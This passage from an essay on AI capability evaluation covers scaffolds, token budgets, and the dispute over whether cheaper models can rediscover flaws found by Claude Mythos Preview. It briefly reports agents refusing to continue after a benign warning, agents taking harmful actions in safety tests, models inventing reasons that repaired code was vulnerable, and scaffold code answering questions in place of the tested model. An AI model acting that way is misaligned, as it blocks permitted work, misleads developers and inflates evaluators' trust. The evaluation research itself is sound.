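Starace's headline figure for Opus is a 28-point gap between 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. That figure leaves out runs that crashed because of a fault in the software connecting the test to Anthropic's service. With those runs counted as wrong, as in the table, the gap is 14 points. Errors of all kinds ended 46 of Opus's 258 runs with the three roles. If all 46 would otherwise have succeeded, the gap would be 32 points, so the true figure is between 14 and 32.

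A more serious problem, which Starace acknowledges, is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had an interactive browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Between those two, which had the same tools, the effect on Opus shrinks to 4 points (70% against 66%). Much of the 28 points could therefore come from the search tool rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

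Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but rejected the prediction because Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most on the harder questions. This conclusion also relies on the ReAct runs. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the score of the weakest model, Haiku, changed the most, by 20 points on the harder questions and 23 on the easier ones. But on the harder questions, Gemini's score changed by 11 points and that of Sonnet, a weaker model, by only 2. A strong model can still do worse with a bad scaffold, but the evidence that sensitivity grows with capability is weak.

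The best scaffold also differed between models. Haiku did nearly twice as well with a rater as with a fixed plan, while Gemini did better with the plan. A tester who tried to be fair by using one of these scaffolds for all five models would have handicapped either Haiku or Gemini.

Two other weaknesses make the results less informative about ordinary use. Starace had planned to let the models reason at length before answering but switched reasoning off to save money. Models that can't reason this way probably gain more from a scaffold that makes them plan. Also, 348 planned runs, all with Claude models, never finished, so comparisons involving Claude are less reliable than those between Gemini and GPT-5.5.

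### Specialised products against general scaffolds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found much less effect on software tasks. It reports a model's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define as the length of task that the model completes half the time. They measure length by how long a skilled person takes. After timing people on tasks that ran from seconds to many hours, they ran each model about eight times per task and fitted a curve to the results:

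chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

t is the time the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the term in brackets is zero, so the model should succeed half the time.

METR takes most of these measurements with ReAct and a second general scaffold, Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them. Sceptics objected that commercial coding products must do better because so much work goes into them. So in February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared the resulting time horizons with those from its usual scaffolds.

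To allow for luck, METR resampled its results many times and counted how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything the general scaffold did better, but neither difference is statistically significant.

Claude Code's score was still rising when its 8 million tokens ran out, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. The lack of improvement may have another cause. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more for a user who did not exist, and Opus in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan after it had produced a bad result. People normally correct these products along the way, but no human does so in METR's tasks. METR also calls its adaptation of the two products rough, so their scores may understate what the products can do.

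### Why a time horizon is a lower bound

According to Starace's account of a later version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues regard their horizons as reasonable lower bounds because better elicitation can make a very large difference. They spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models, and less on the others. More tuning might produce a longer horizon with the same network.

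The human timings also tend to make horizon estimates too low. Kwa and colleagues rate a task's length using only successful human attempts. On long tasks, more than half of the attempts often fail, and the people who succeed are likely to be the faster ones. If a task is harder than its rating suggests, a model that completes it has a longer horizon than the curve indicates.

Neither argument makes the horizon a lower bound on performance in an ordinary job. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, but a maintainer might have done the equivalent work in 6 to 22 minutes. The models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those without clear feedback.

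### Reconciling the two results

The choice of tools explains part of the difference between Starace's result and METR's. All of METR's scaffolds provide a command line, from which a coding agent can do nearly everything, whereas Starace's scaffolds gave the models different ways to reach the web.

METR also compared only scaffolds that suited the model well. It used Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and its preliminary measurements suggest that each model does better in that scaffold than in the other. Starace put every model in every scaffold, including some that suited it badly. METR's own figures are therefore some evidence that the scaffold matters, even though the commercial products brought no further gain.

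The two studies also use different scales. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its ordinary horizon. If it is five times shorter, the formula implies that doubling the horizon raises success on a borderline task from 50% to about 65%. A 14-point gap like the one for Opus would then roughly match a doubling of the horizon. METR concludes only that the difference between scaffolds probably isn't huge, and a test that finds no significant difference could have missed a moderate one.

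### Telling the agent how its environment works

Leaving out information can hurt performance far more than choosing the wrong loop. For *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built working imitations of Gmail, Slack, and Google Calendar, Docs and Drive. They gave agents office tasks, then checked what had changed in the databases. All six models ran in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from any company.

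Without guidance about the services, the agents succeeded on 0 to 8% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Li and colleagues then added documentation of each service's commands and a page of ten general rules, such as processing every item and not just the first few. Success rates rose to between 39 and 63%, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 63%.

Li and colleagues call the low scores an "information floor", and the logs support that description. Between 39 and 65% of the unguided runs ended within three steps, and the agents caused over a thousand errors by using commands they had made up. A sentence missing from Project Naptime's prompt had a similar but smaller effect.

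The commercial scaffolds supplied some of the missing information by default. Without the added guidance, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 1% of tasks in OpenClaw and 30% in Codex. With it, success rates in OpenClaw and the commercial scaffolds differed by at most 6 percentage points. Scaffolds may matter little once each provides the information the model needs, which fits METR's result.

Some failures had nothing to do with skill. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs after a message warned that authentication was disabled, but it continued after the same message in Codex. Without guidance, the agents took harmful actions in at most 4% of the safety tests, compared with 7 to 23% with guidance. Testing them only without guidance would therefore have understated both their capabilities and their risks.

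The guidance belongs in the resource set. Documentation is reasonable to include, since a new employee would have it. The ten rules are more questionable because Li and colleagues wrote them after studying 1,200 runs on most of the same tasks, and they warn that the gain may be smaller on new tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 55 to 60% with the documentation alone, so the bound for those models hardly depends on the rules. Li and colleagues also used these tasks while refining the documentation, so the bound may still depend on how well the documentation fits them.

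### Adding up the successes of several scaffolds

When scaffolds succeed on different tasks, their combined results cover more tasks than the best scaffold solves alone. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading open-source scaffolds on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real coding issues. All five used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the others solved between 102 and 119. All five solved the same 52 issues, and 184 were solved by at least one.

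For each of the 184 issues, someone has shown a way to get GPT-4o to solve it. The figure of 184 is therefore a count of separate lower bounds, one per issue. It isn't a score that any agent achieved. In the notation used earlier, the difference is between choosing one strategy e for all the tasks and choosing the best strategy for each task:

highest total over e of p(M, e, x) ≤ total of the highest p(M, e, x) for each task x

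The left side corresponds to the 147 and the right side to the 184. An agent could reach 184 if it knew in advance which scaffold suited which issue. It could also run all five and submit the best result, but it would need five times as many attempts and a way to recognise a correct repair. The benchmark's hidden tests can identify correct repairs, but a programmer with a new bug doesn't have them. Picking one of the five results at random would solve only about 114 to 121 issues on average, fewer than using the best scaffold alone.

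Hao and colleagues conclude that even the best scaffold leaves 37 solvable issues unsolved. Some of these failures may be due to luck, since five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more issues than one run. Running the best scaffold five times would show how much of the increase from 147 to 184 comes from using different scaffolds and how much from extra attempts.

They also built ReCreate, a system that improves scaffolds automatically. One model reads the logs of another model's runs and rewrites its prompts, tools and procedures. Some of the faults found in the logs are simple. On coding tasks, for example, agents often saved their changes in a way that left the submission empty, and adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. Across 13 sets of tasks, the small model GPT-5-mini averaged 66% with the rewritten scaffolds and 61% with the best competing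 method.

However, Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-5-mini, rewrote the scaffolds. When GPT-5-mini rewrote them itself, the results did not beat human-designed scaffolds in most subjects. The 66% is a lower bound for GPT-5-mini with a scaffold written by Opus 4.5, just as the successes with Incalmo were lower bounds for a model with code written by Incalmo's developers.

### Budget as a resource

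The rule for added resources also applies to the token budget, because a tester with a larger budget can always stop the model early. A model that succeeds with a small budget can therefore also succeed with a larger one, but a failure with a small budget is little evidence of how the model would do with more.

A low token budget can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, describes tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, well above common practice. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so an individual could afford to achieve these results.

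Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If the pattern held, another gain as large as the one from 10 to 50 million tokens would take 250 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI cautions that there were enough runs to show the effect but too few for precise success rates.

The same pattern appeared in The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack simulation. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the average by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the tester. The best single run reached 22 steps. Some of the averages at 100 million tokens are rough because AISI ran several models only five times with that budget.

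Within months, models were completing the whole attack. After the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished it in three of ten attempts. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. All of these tests allowed 100 million tokens.

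The American models also ran with their safeguards switched off, so their results are lower bounds for the models, not for the products available to the public. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so other people could try it with better scaffolds and larger budgets, and they may get a much higher success rate than the one in ten it achieved here.

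### How a fixed budget distorts the picture of progress

Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human completion times on 289 software and security tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed for each. The number of tokens grows roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2, though individual tasks vary a lot.

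AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack in The Last Ones, and none of the models it tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who set a limit of 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks, even by Mythos Preview.

AISI chose a low limit of 2.5 million tokens when estimating time horizons for security tasks so that it could compare models over several years. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the time horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. These horizons use an 80% success rate, so they aren't directly comparable to METR's usual ones.

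The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because it lies beyond the longest task AISI tested, which takes an expert 12 hours. AISI itself had found that without the low limit, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It is safer to conclude that the low limit hid a large improvement than that the improvement was sevenfold.

### Where more tokens don't help

The gains vary widely between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. They used one plain scaffold throughout, which summarised the earlier part of a run when it became too long for the model to read. These are the average gains from the highest budget in common use to the highest they tried:

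| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Highest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

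The gains in software were small partly because the starting budget was already large. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, which is consistent with METR's finding that a fourfold increase from 8 million hardly mattered. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget more than 600 times as large barely improved performance. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its work, for instance by running a program, and it can't check its answer to a medical question this way. The FrontierMath result is the least certain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems.

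A model's score can fall as it uses more tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that two small open models did best on competition mathematics at about 12,000 tokens and got worse beyond that. A tester with a larger budget can avoid the loss by stopping the model at about 12,000 tokens. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models eventually stopped improving as their runs got longer.

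Models also differ in how efficiently they use tokens, so an equal budget doesn't restrict them all equally. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A limit of 15 million would have interrupted much of GLM's work but left most of Astra's unaffected.

### What else comes with a larger budget

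McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a run as successful if any of them was right. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is a separate resource, which an attacker usually gets automatically because a break-in either works or doesn't, but someone with an open research question has nobody to ask whether an answer is right.

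Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because a model could give the right answer, switch to a different one and still get credit. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. A score under the more generous rule shows only that the right answer appeared somewhere in the run.

How the tester divides the tokens also matters. With the same total, ten short attempts at each Humanity's Last Exam question produced at least one correct answer for 61% of the questions, compared with 42% for one long attempt. On FrontierMath the gain was only 3 points, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten attempts than with one.

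### Telling whether the budget caused a failure

A tester can learn about many budgets from one set of long runs. A run that succeeds after 6 million tokens counts as a failure for any smaller budget and a success for any larger one. The tester can then plot the share of successful runs against the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, more tokens would probably bring more successes.

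The success rates at the low end of such a curve are also lower bounds. METR tells its agents how many tokens they have left and notes that an agent with too few may rush to submit something at the end. A model told it has only 5 million tokens might work faster than one told it has 50 million, so its success rate at 5 million could be higher than the curve shows.

It also helps to record why each failed run ended. On SWE-Bench Pro, 99% of the unsuccessful runs with feedback stopped because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, 39% had used up their tokens. The runs that used up their tokens are the obvious ones to repeat with a larger budget. If the model kept repeating itself, the money is probably better spent on trying a different prompt or scaffold.

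## When the task or the scaffold contains the answer

A new prompt or scaffold can also turn a failure into a success by supplying part of the answer. If a tester asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon and mentions that the early departures are worth checking, a correct booking is weaker evidence that the model can search for fares. In April 2026, two security companies publicly disagreed about how much this kind of help had contributed to a set of impressive results.

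The dispute began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, limited access to it, and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. Claude first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the most promising. Their prompt amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program," and they could run the program to test their guesses. Finally, another copy judged whether each report was real and worth pursuing.

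About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

### One function and a single call

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, soon replied that much cheaper models could do a lot of this work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, tested eight of them on two of Anthropic's showcase examples.

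One example was a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which copied data from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit. Fort gave eight models only the function that contained the flaw and some context, including that the length of the data came from the network. Each model got a single call and no tools. All eight reported the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

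The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler, combining a missing check with the way very large numbers wrap round, as an old car's mileage counter returns to zero. Fort graded the answers, and only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, recovered the full reasoning. Kimi K2 came close with an A−, and the other six models' grades ranged from B+ to F. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust.

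Fort concludes that the software and expertise used to direct a model and check its work matter more than the model itself. Finding flaws involves several tasks, such as choosing where to look, recognising a flaw and weeding out false alarms, and his ranking of the models changed completely from one task to the next. A cheap model can also read far more code for the same money.

Fort acknowledges that the models did not have to find the function and that some prompts contained hints, such as advice to consider wraparound. He also notes that no model had tools or could run code. He does not claim that open models can find and exploit these flaws from start to finish, or that Mythos Preview is not very capable.

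### The repaired function

Every function in these two tests contained a flaw. A control case is a test item on which the right answer is "nothing here", and a reader, Chase Brower, supplied one. Brower gave the repaired FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, which still reported a flaw. Fort called this a very fair test, ran six models three times on each version, and published the results on 9 April:

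| Model | Flawed function: runs that reported a flaw | Repaired function: runs that correctly reported none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A program that printed "vulnerable" for every input would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the flawed function, so detection alone sets only a very weak lower bound on capability. The last three models in the table gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was there, so someone who saw only their verdicts would have learned nothing about the code.

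The six models together reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed function and in 12 of 18 on the repaired one. If they scanned 10,000 functions at these rates, and 100 had flaws, they would report all 100 along with 6,600 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only about 1.5% of the reports would be correct. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function looks almost identical to a flawed one. Fort also thinks his prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws.

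The models' explanations provide more evidence than their verdicts. On the flawed function, the models identified the missing check and worked out how much room the data had. On the repaired function, their most common argument was that a negative length could get past the new check, which is impossible because the program stores the length as a number that can't be negative. The models that argued this had evidently noticed the repair and invented a reason why it would fail. Overall, the models could explain the flaw when it was present but couldn't reliably tell whether it was present.

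A better success criterion would require the right answer on both versions. GPT-OSS-120b met it in all three pairs of runs, although three out of three only supports a success rate of at least 37%. It also failed another of Fort's control cases, which GPT-OSS-20b got right. This was a short exercise that resembles a well-known flaw but is harmless because the code discards the user's input. The model that did better on one control case did worse on the other, so a tester needs many control cases to estimate how often a model raises false alarms.

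A model can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 real code flaws and the repaired version of each, and compared the models' explanations with the actual causes. Of the correct verdicts, 30.3% rested on wrong reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and called the flawed one "good practice", so a developer who followed its report would have left the flaw in place.

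### Whole files and plain prompts

On 17 April Semgrep, which sells software that scans code for flaws, published a test without AISLE's hints. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes running five models eight times each with a plain request to find the vulnerability. The models got either the whole file or only the function that contained the flaw. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was the right flaw, with at least part of the explanation:

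| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 or 8 |

The table gives two figures where Semgrep's totals and its run-by-run records differ by one. Semgrep also writes that DeepSeek failed every time on the FreeBSD function, but its records contradict this.

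Narrowing the task from a file to a function raised the successes from 3 in 80 runs to at least 54 in 80. The count also depends on what qualifies as a success. On the whole FreeBSD file, Opus named the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after proposing a different flaw. Someone willing to check every suggestion would count those runs as successes. Gemini named the FreeBSD function in all eight of its function-level runs without giving the mechanism, which shows little when there is only one function to name.

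Semgrep concludes that none of the models find the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints", and accuses AISLE of describing how each flaw works in its prompts. The conclusion is too strong for the FreeBSD flaw, which Opus and GPT-5.4 explained in every run when given a plain prompt and only the function. They missed full marks only because they left out a particular detail. DeepSeek R1 was much less reliable with Semgrep's prompt, so AISLE's context may have helped weaker models, but three of R1's eight runs with Semgrep's prompt produced no answer.

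The charge is much stronger for OpenBSD. Semgrep divided the explanation into three elements, and models given the function usually found two of them. They found the third, which appears to be the wraparound, in only 4 of 40 runs, and in one of those DeepSeek then called the code safe. AISLE's hint pointed directly to wraparound but did not give the whole answer. Even with the hint, only two of AISLE's eight models worked out clearly how wraparound defeats the checks, and DeepSeek R1 dismissed the possibility.

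A correct hint can help less than expected. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models flawed and repaired functions along with notes from a code-analysis program. True notes about which checks were present raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. False notes that a missing check was present lowered detection of real flaws by as much as 19 points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the model looked for the check and found it.

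The same method could settle how much AISLE's hint contributed. A tester would run a model on the OpenBSD function with and without the hint, then on the repaired function with the hint. If the model still reported a wraparound flaw in the repaired function, the hint would be a likely source of its original success. Semgrep didn't test repaired code either, and it asked the models to find "the" vulnerability, which implied that there was one. Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), by the company's founder, objects that rediscovering a known flaw means little without the false-positive rate, and this also applies to Semgrep's own successes.

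In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, university researchers David and Gervais (2026) tested a setup between a bare model call and a full search. For each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, they gave three models the right file and tools for reading it, but no hints. In 18 attempts per model, GPT-5.5 found the target flaw five times and Kimi K2 never did. A model they call Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, but the identifier they list belongs to Claude Opus 4, which is about a year older. All nine attempts at the OpenBSD flaw failed.

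Kimi K2's results suggest how much the narrowing contributed. The model reported the FreeBSD flaw every time when Fort gave it the function and some context, but in none of three attempts when David and Gervais gave it the whole file. It instead proposed several nearby problems, which fit the usual pattern of models settling early on something else in the file that looked suspicious. Some of those suggestions may have been real flaws, but David and Gervais counted only the target. They call for matching tests on files without flaws, because otherwise a model that reports many speculative flaws can look more useful than it is.

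### A scanner that reads every file

Fort answers the objection about narrowing by arguing that a good scaffold does the narrowing itself, as Anthropic's did by ranking files. He had already tested this before Semgrep's post appeared. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner called nano-analyzer, which reads everything instead of choosing where to look. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. In a second call, the model looks for flaws, using the briefing and examples of common mistakes. It then reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds, during which it can search the rest of the code. The finding is kept or rejected in a final call.

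Fort ran six models on the whole FreeBSD file, three times before the repair and three times after it. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly stayed silent about it in 17 of 18. Three of the models had also taken the earlier test, so their results show what the scanner changed:

| Model | Flaw found: function, one call | Flaw found: file, scanner | Repair recognised: function, one call | Repair recognised: file, scanner |
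|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In his first post, Fort called the models' performance on isolated functions an upper bound on their performance in an autonomous scan. That was roughly right for detection but wrong for false alarms, where GPT-OSS-20b went from always wrong to always right. This is good evidence for his view that the system matters. It also makes Semgrep's failures weaker evidence about the models, since GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in two of eight runs with a plain prompt and in all three runs with the scanner.

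The control was narrow, however, because Fort counted only reports of this flaw. A run could raise other false alarms about the repaired file and still pass. AISLE also knew the target in advance and had tuned the scanner's prompts for this broad type of flaw. On 15 flaws that AISLE's main system had found in the encryption library OpenSSL, the scanner reliably detected only a handful. Fort reports no attempt to use the scanner to rediscover the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

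Reading everything also makes false alarms matter more. Fort scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's kernel, and hundreds of findings remained after the models' own review. He used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed at least one when he published. He also reported a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity was still under review.

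These were new discoveries, so no prompt could have contained the answer. But the resource set includes the coding assistants and the people who used them, and the advertised cost of under $100 covers only the scans and tests. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were false. The test with the known flaw also doesn't show that the flaw would have ranked high enough among the hundreds for anyone to look at it.

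AISLE later relied more on new discoveries. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims that the company's system matches Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws. He adds in a forum comment that AISLE found six flaws in the data-transfer program curl after Mythos Preview had searched it and found one. This is better evidence than rediscovery, but it doesn't establish that the two systems are equally good, because two searchers of quite different ability will often each find something the other missed. In the same comment, Fort describes AISLE's cheaper models as "purposefully finetuned for the task", so the evidence concerns a specialised system more than a cheap model that anyone can rent.

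AISLE and Semgrep both have a commercial interest in the outcome. AISLE sells a system of the kind that Fort considers decisive. Semgrep sells conventional software for picking out suspicious code, which its post recommends using before a model examines the code. Anthropic sells the models. AISLE and Semgrep both published enough detail for readers to check their headlines against the results. Their results agree on the main finding, that models find these flaws far more often when something else has already narrowed the search.

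### The bound at each stage

Of the four abilities in dispute, exploiting a known flaw got the weakest test. Fort asked seven of the models whether an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and his prompt supplied the main facts about the system's defences. All seven reasoned correctly from those facts. He then described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome. None of the models proposed the same solution, though several suggested alternatives that he found plausible but nobody tested.

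| Stage | What the tests support for the cheaper models | Help to list in the resource set |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the place | No bound on choosing where to look; a scanner can avoid the choice | A tester who picks the function or file, or a scanner that reads every file |
| Recognising the flaw | Several can explain the FreeBSD flaw; GPT-OSS-120b explained the OpenBSD flaw in full once | The function and context, or the scanner's prompts; for OpenBSD, a hint about wraparound |
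| Rejecting false alarms | GPT-OSS-120b, and GPT-OSS-20b with the scanner, can recognise one particular repair | For GPT-OSS-20b, several rounds of review; for a whole kernel, people and coding assistants |
| Building on it | They can write plausible plans; no bound on working attacks | The flaw and the relevant defences, described in the prompt |

Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw without a hint, using Anthropic's scaffold and about a thousand runs. This supports a lower bound on the model's ability to do the first three stages together, but it doesn't show how much of that work a cheaper model could have done in the same scaffold.

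Semgrep's founder thinks Mythos Preview's largest advance was in building working exploits. That ability also helps separate real flaws from false alarms, because a working exploit proves that the flaw exists.

### Scaffolds written by stronger models

AISLE's hints were a sentence or two long, so a reader could see what they gave away. A scaffold can contain far more help, in a thousand lines of code that few people will read. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write scaffolds that would help a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The questions came from four sets. Each model writing a scaffold got 195 questions with answers, and it tested and revised its work. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

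Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488. Over 57 runs with different scaffolds it averaged 0.763, a gain of 0.275, and the best run reached 0.912. The network was the same throughout, but that does not by itself show that GPT-5.4-mini had been capable of about 0.9 all along.

However, the scaffolds often answered questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In one set of stories, the answer usually depended on whether a character had seen something change, and builders wrote rules for this in code. In the runs that recorded where each answer came from, code answered about 94% of those questions on average. One run scored 0.879 with code written by Claude Opus 4.7 answering all 3,900 questions. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with a random guesser would not have changed that score, so the score sets no useful bound on GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, code answered 86% of the questions and left about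 550 for the model.

Across the runs, scaffolds that answered more questions with code tended to score higher (correlation 0.72). Qian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that scaffolding mainly recovers ability that a model has but doesn't reliably use, because the gains were largest where the model had started lowest. But the same pattern would appear if the model contributed nothing. For example, a program that scores 0.9 by itself adds 0.4 to a model that starts at 0.5 and 0.1 to one that starts at 0.8.

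The gain therefore has to be split according to where the answers came from. When a scaffold prompts GPT-5.4-mini to reason first, or correctly parses an oddly formatted answer, the improvement is ordinary elicitation and raises the lower bound for GPT-5.4-mini. When code supplies the answer, the success is the system's as a whole and is evidence of the builder's skill. Qian and colleagues don't regard such shortcuts as cheating, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the builder understands the task. But a rule that gives the right answer is poor evidence that anything in the system can reason about beliefs.

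The average also includes six runs in which GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffold. These runs averaged 0.681, a gain of 0.19. All of that gain counts toward GPT-5.4-mini's capabilities, even where its code produced the answers, as long as the resource set includes the coding product it worked in, the 195 answered questions and the rounds of testing. The runs with other builders averaged about 0.77. The additional 0.09 depended on scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini didn't write, so it can't raise the lower bound on what GPT-5.4-mini can do without them.

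## Checking a capability claim

In the scaffold experiment, a reviewer who saw only the scores would have credited GPT-5.4-mini with answers that came from code. The eight checks below catch this kind of error and several others. Their order matters. For example, a reviewer needs to know what an agent had to do and what it was allowed to use before deciding whether it cheated.

| Check | What to ask | False conclusion it prevents |
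|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated claim | What exactly did the system have to do? | A finished product is a good product |
| 2. Resource set | What did the model have, and what else did the tester try? | The model would do as well in a plainer setup |
| 3. Human help | Who stepped in, when and why? | The agent did it alone |
| 4. Logs | What happened on the way to the result? | A good result means that nothing went wrong |
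| 5. Cheating | Could the system have passed without doing the task? | Passing the test means having the skill |
| 6. Prior exposure | Could the answer have reached the model beforehand? | The model worked it out |
| 7. Scoring | What could the grader have missed? | Whatever the grader accepted is correct |
| 8. Repetition | Has anyone else got the same result? | It would happen again |

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues, is the best guide to most of these checks. It covers tests in which an agent gets one or a few long, messy, realistic jobs that would take a person days or weeks. Testers rely more on a close reading of the agent's logs than on a score. Carlini's C compiler counts as one of these tests even though the agents worked offline, because Kapoor and colleagues look at the overall pattern and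 don't require every feature.

Some researchers argue that a tester needs a large sample only to measure average performance. A single run can show what an agent can do under favourable conditions, so people may learn of a worrying ability before it becomes common. These researchers accept that a few runs can't rank models.

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations to people who run such tests:

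- say what ability the test measures and what would follow from a success
- let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did
- analyse the logs and publish them
- have a second program watch the agent during the run and flag anything odd
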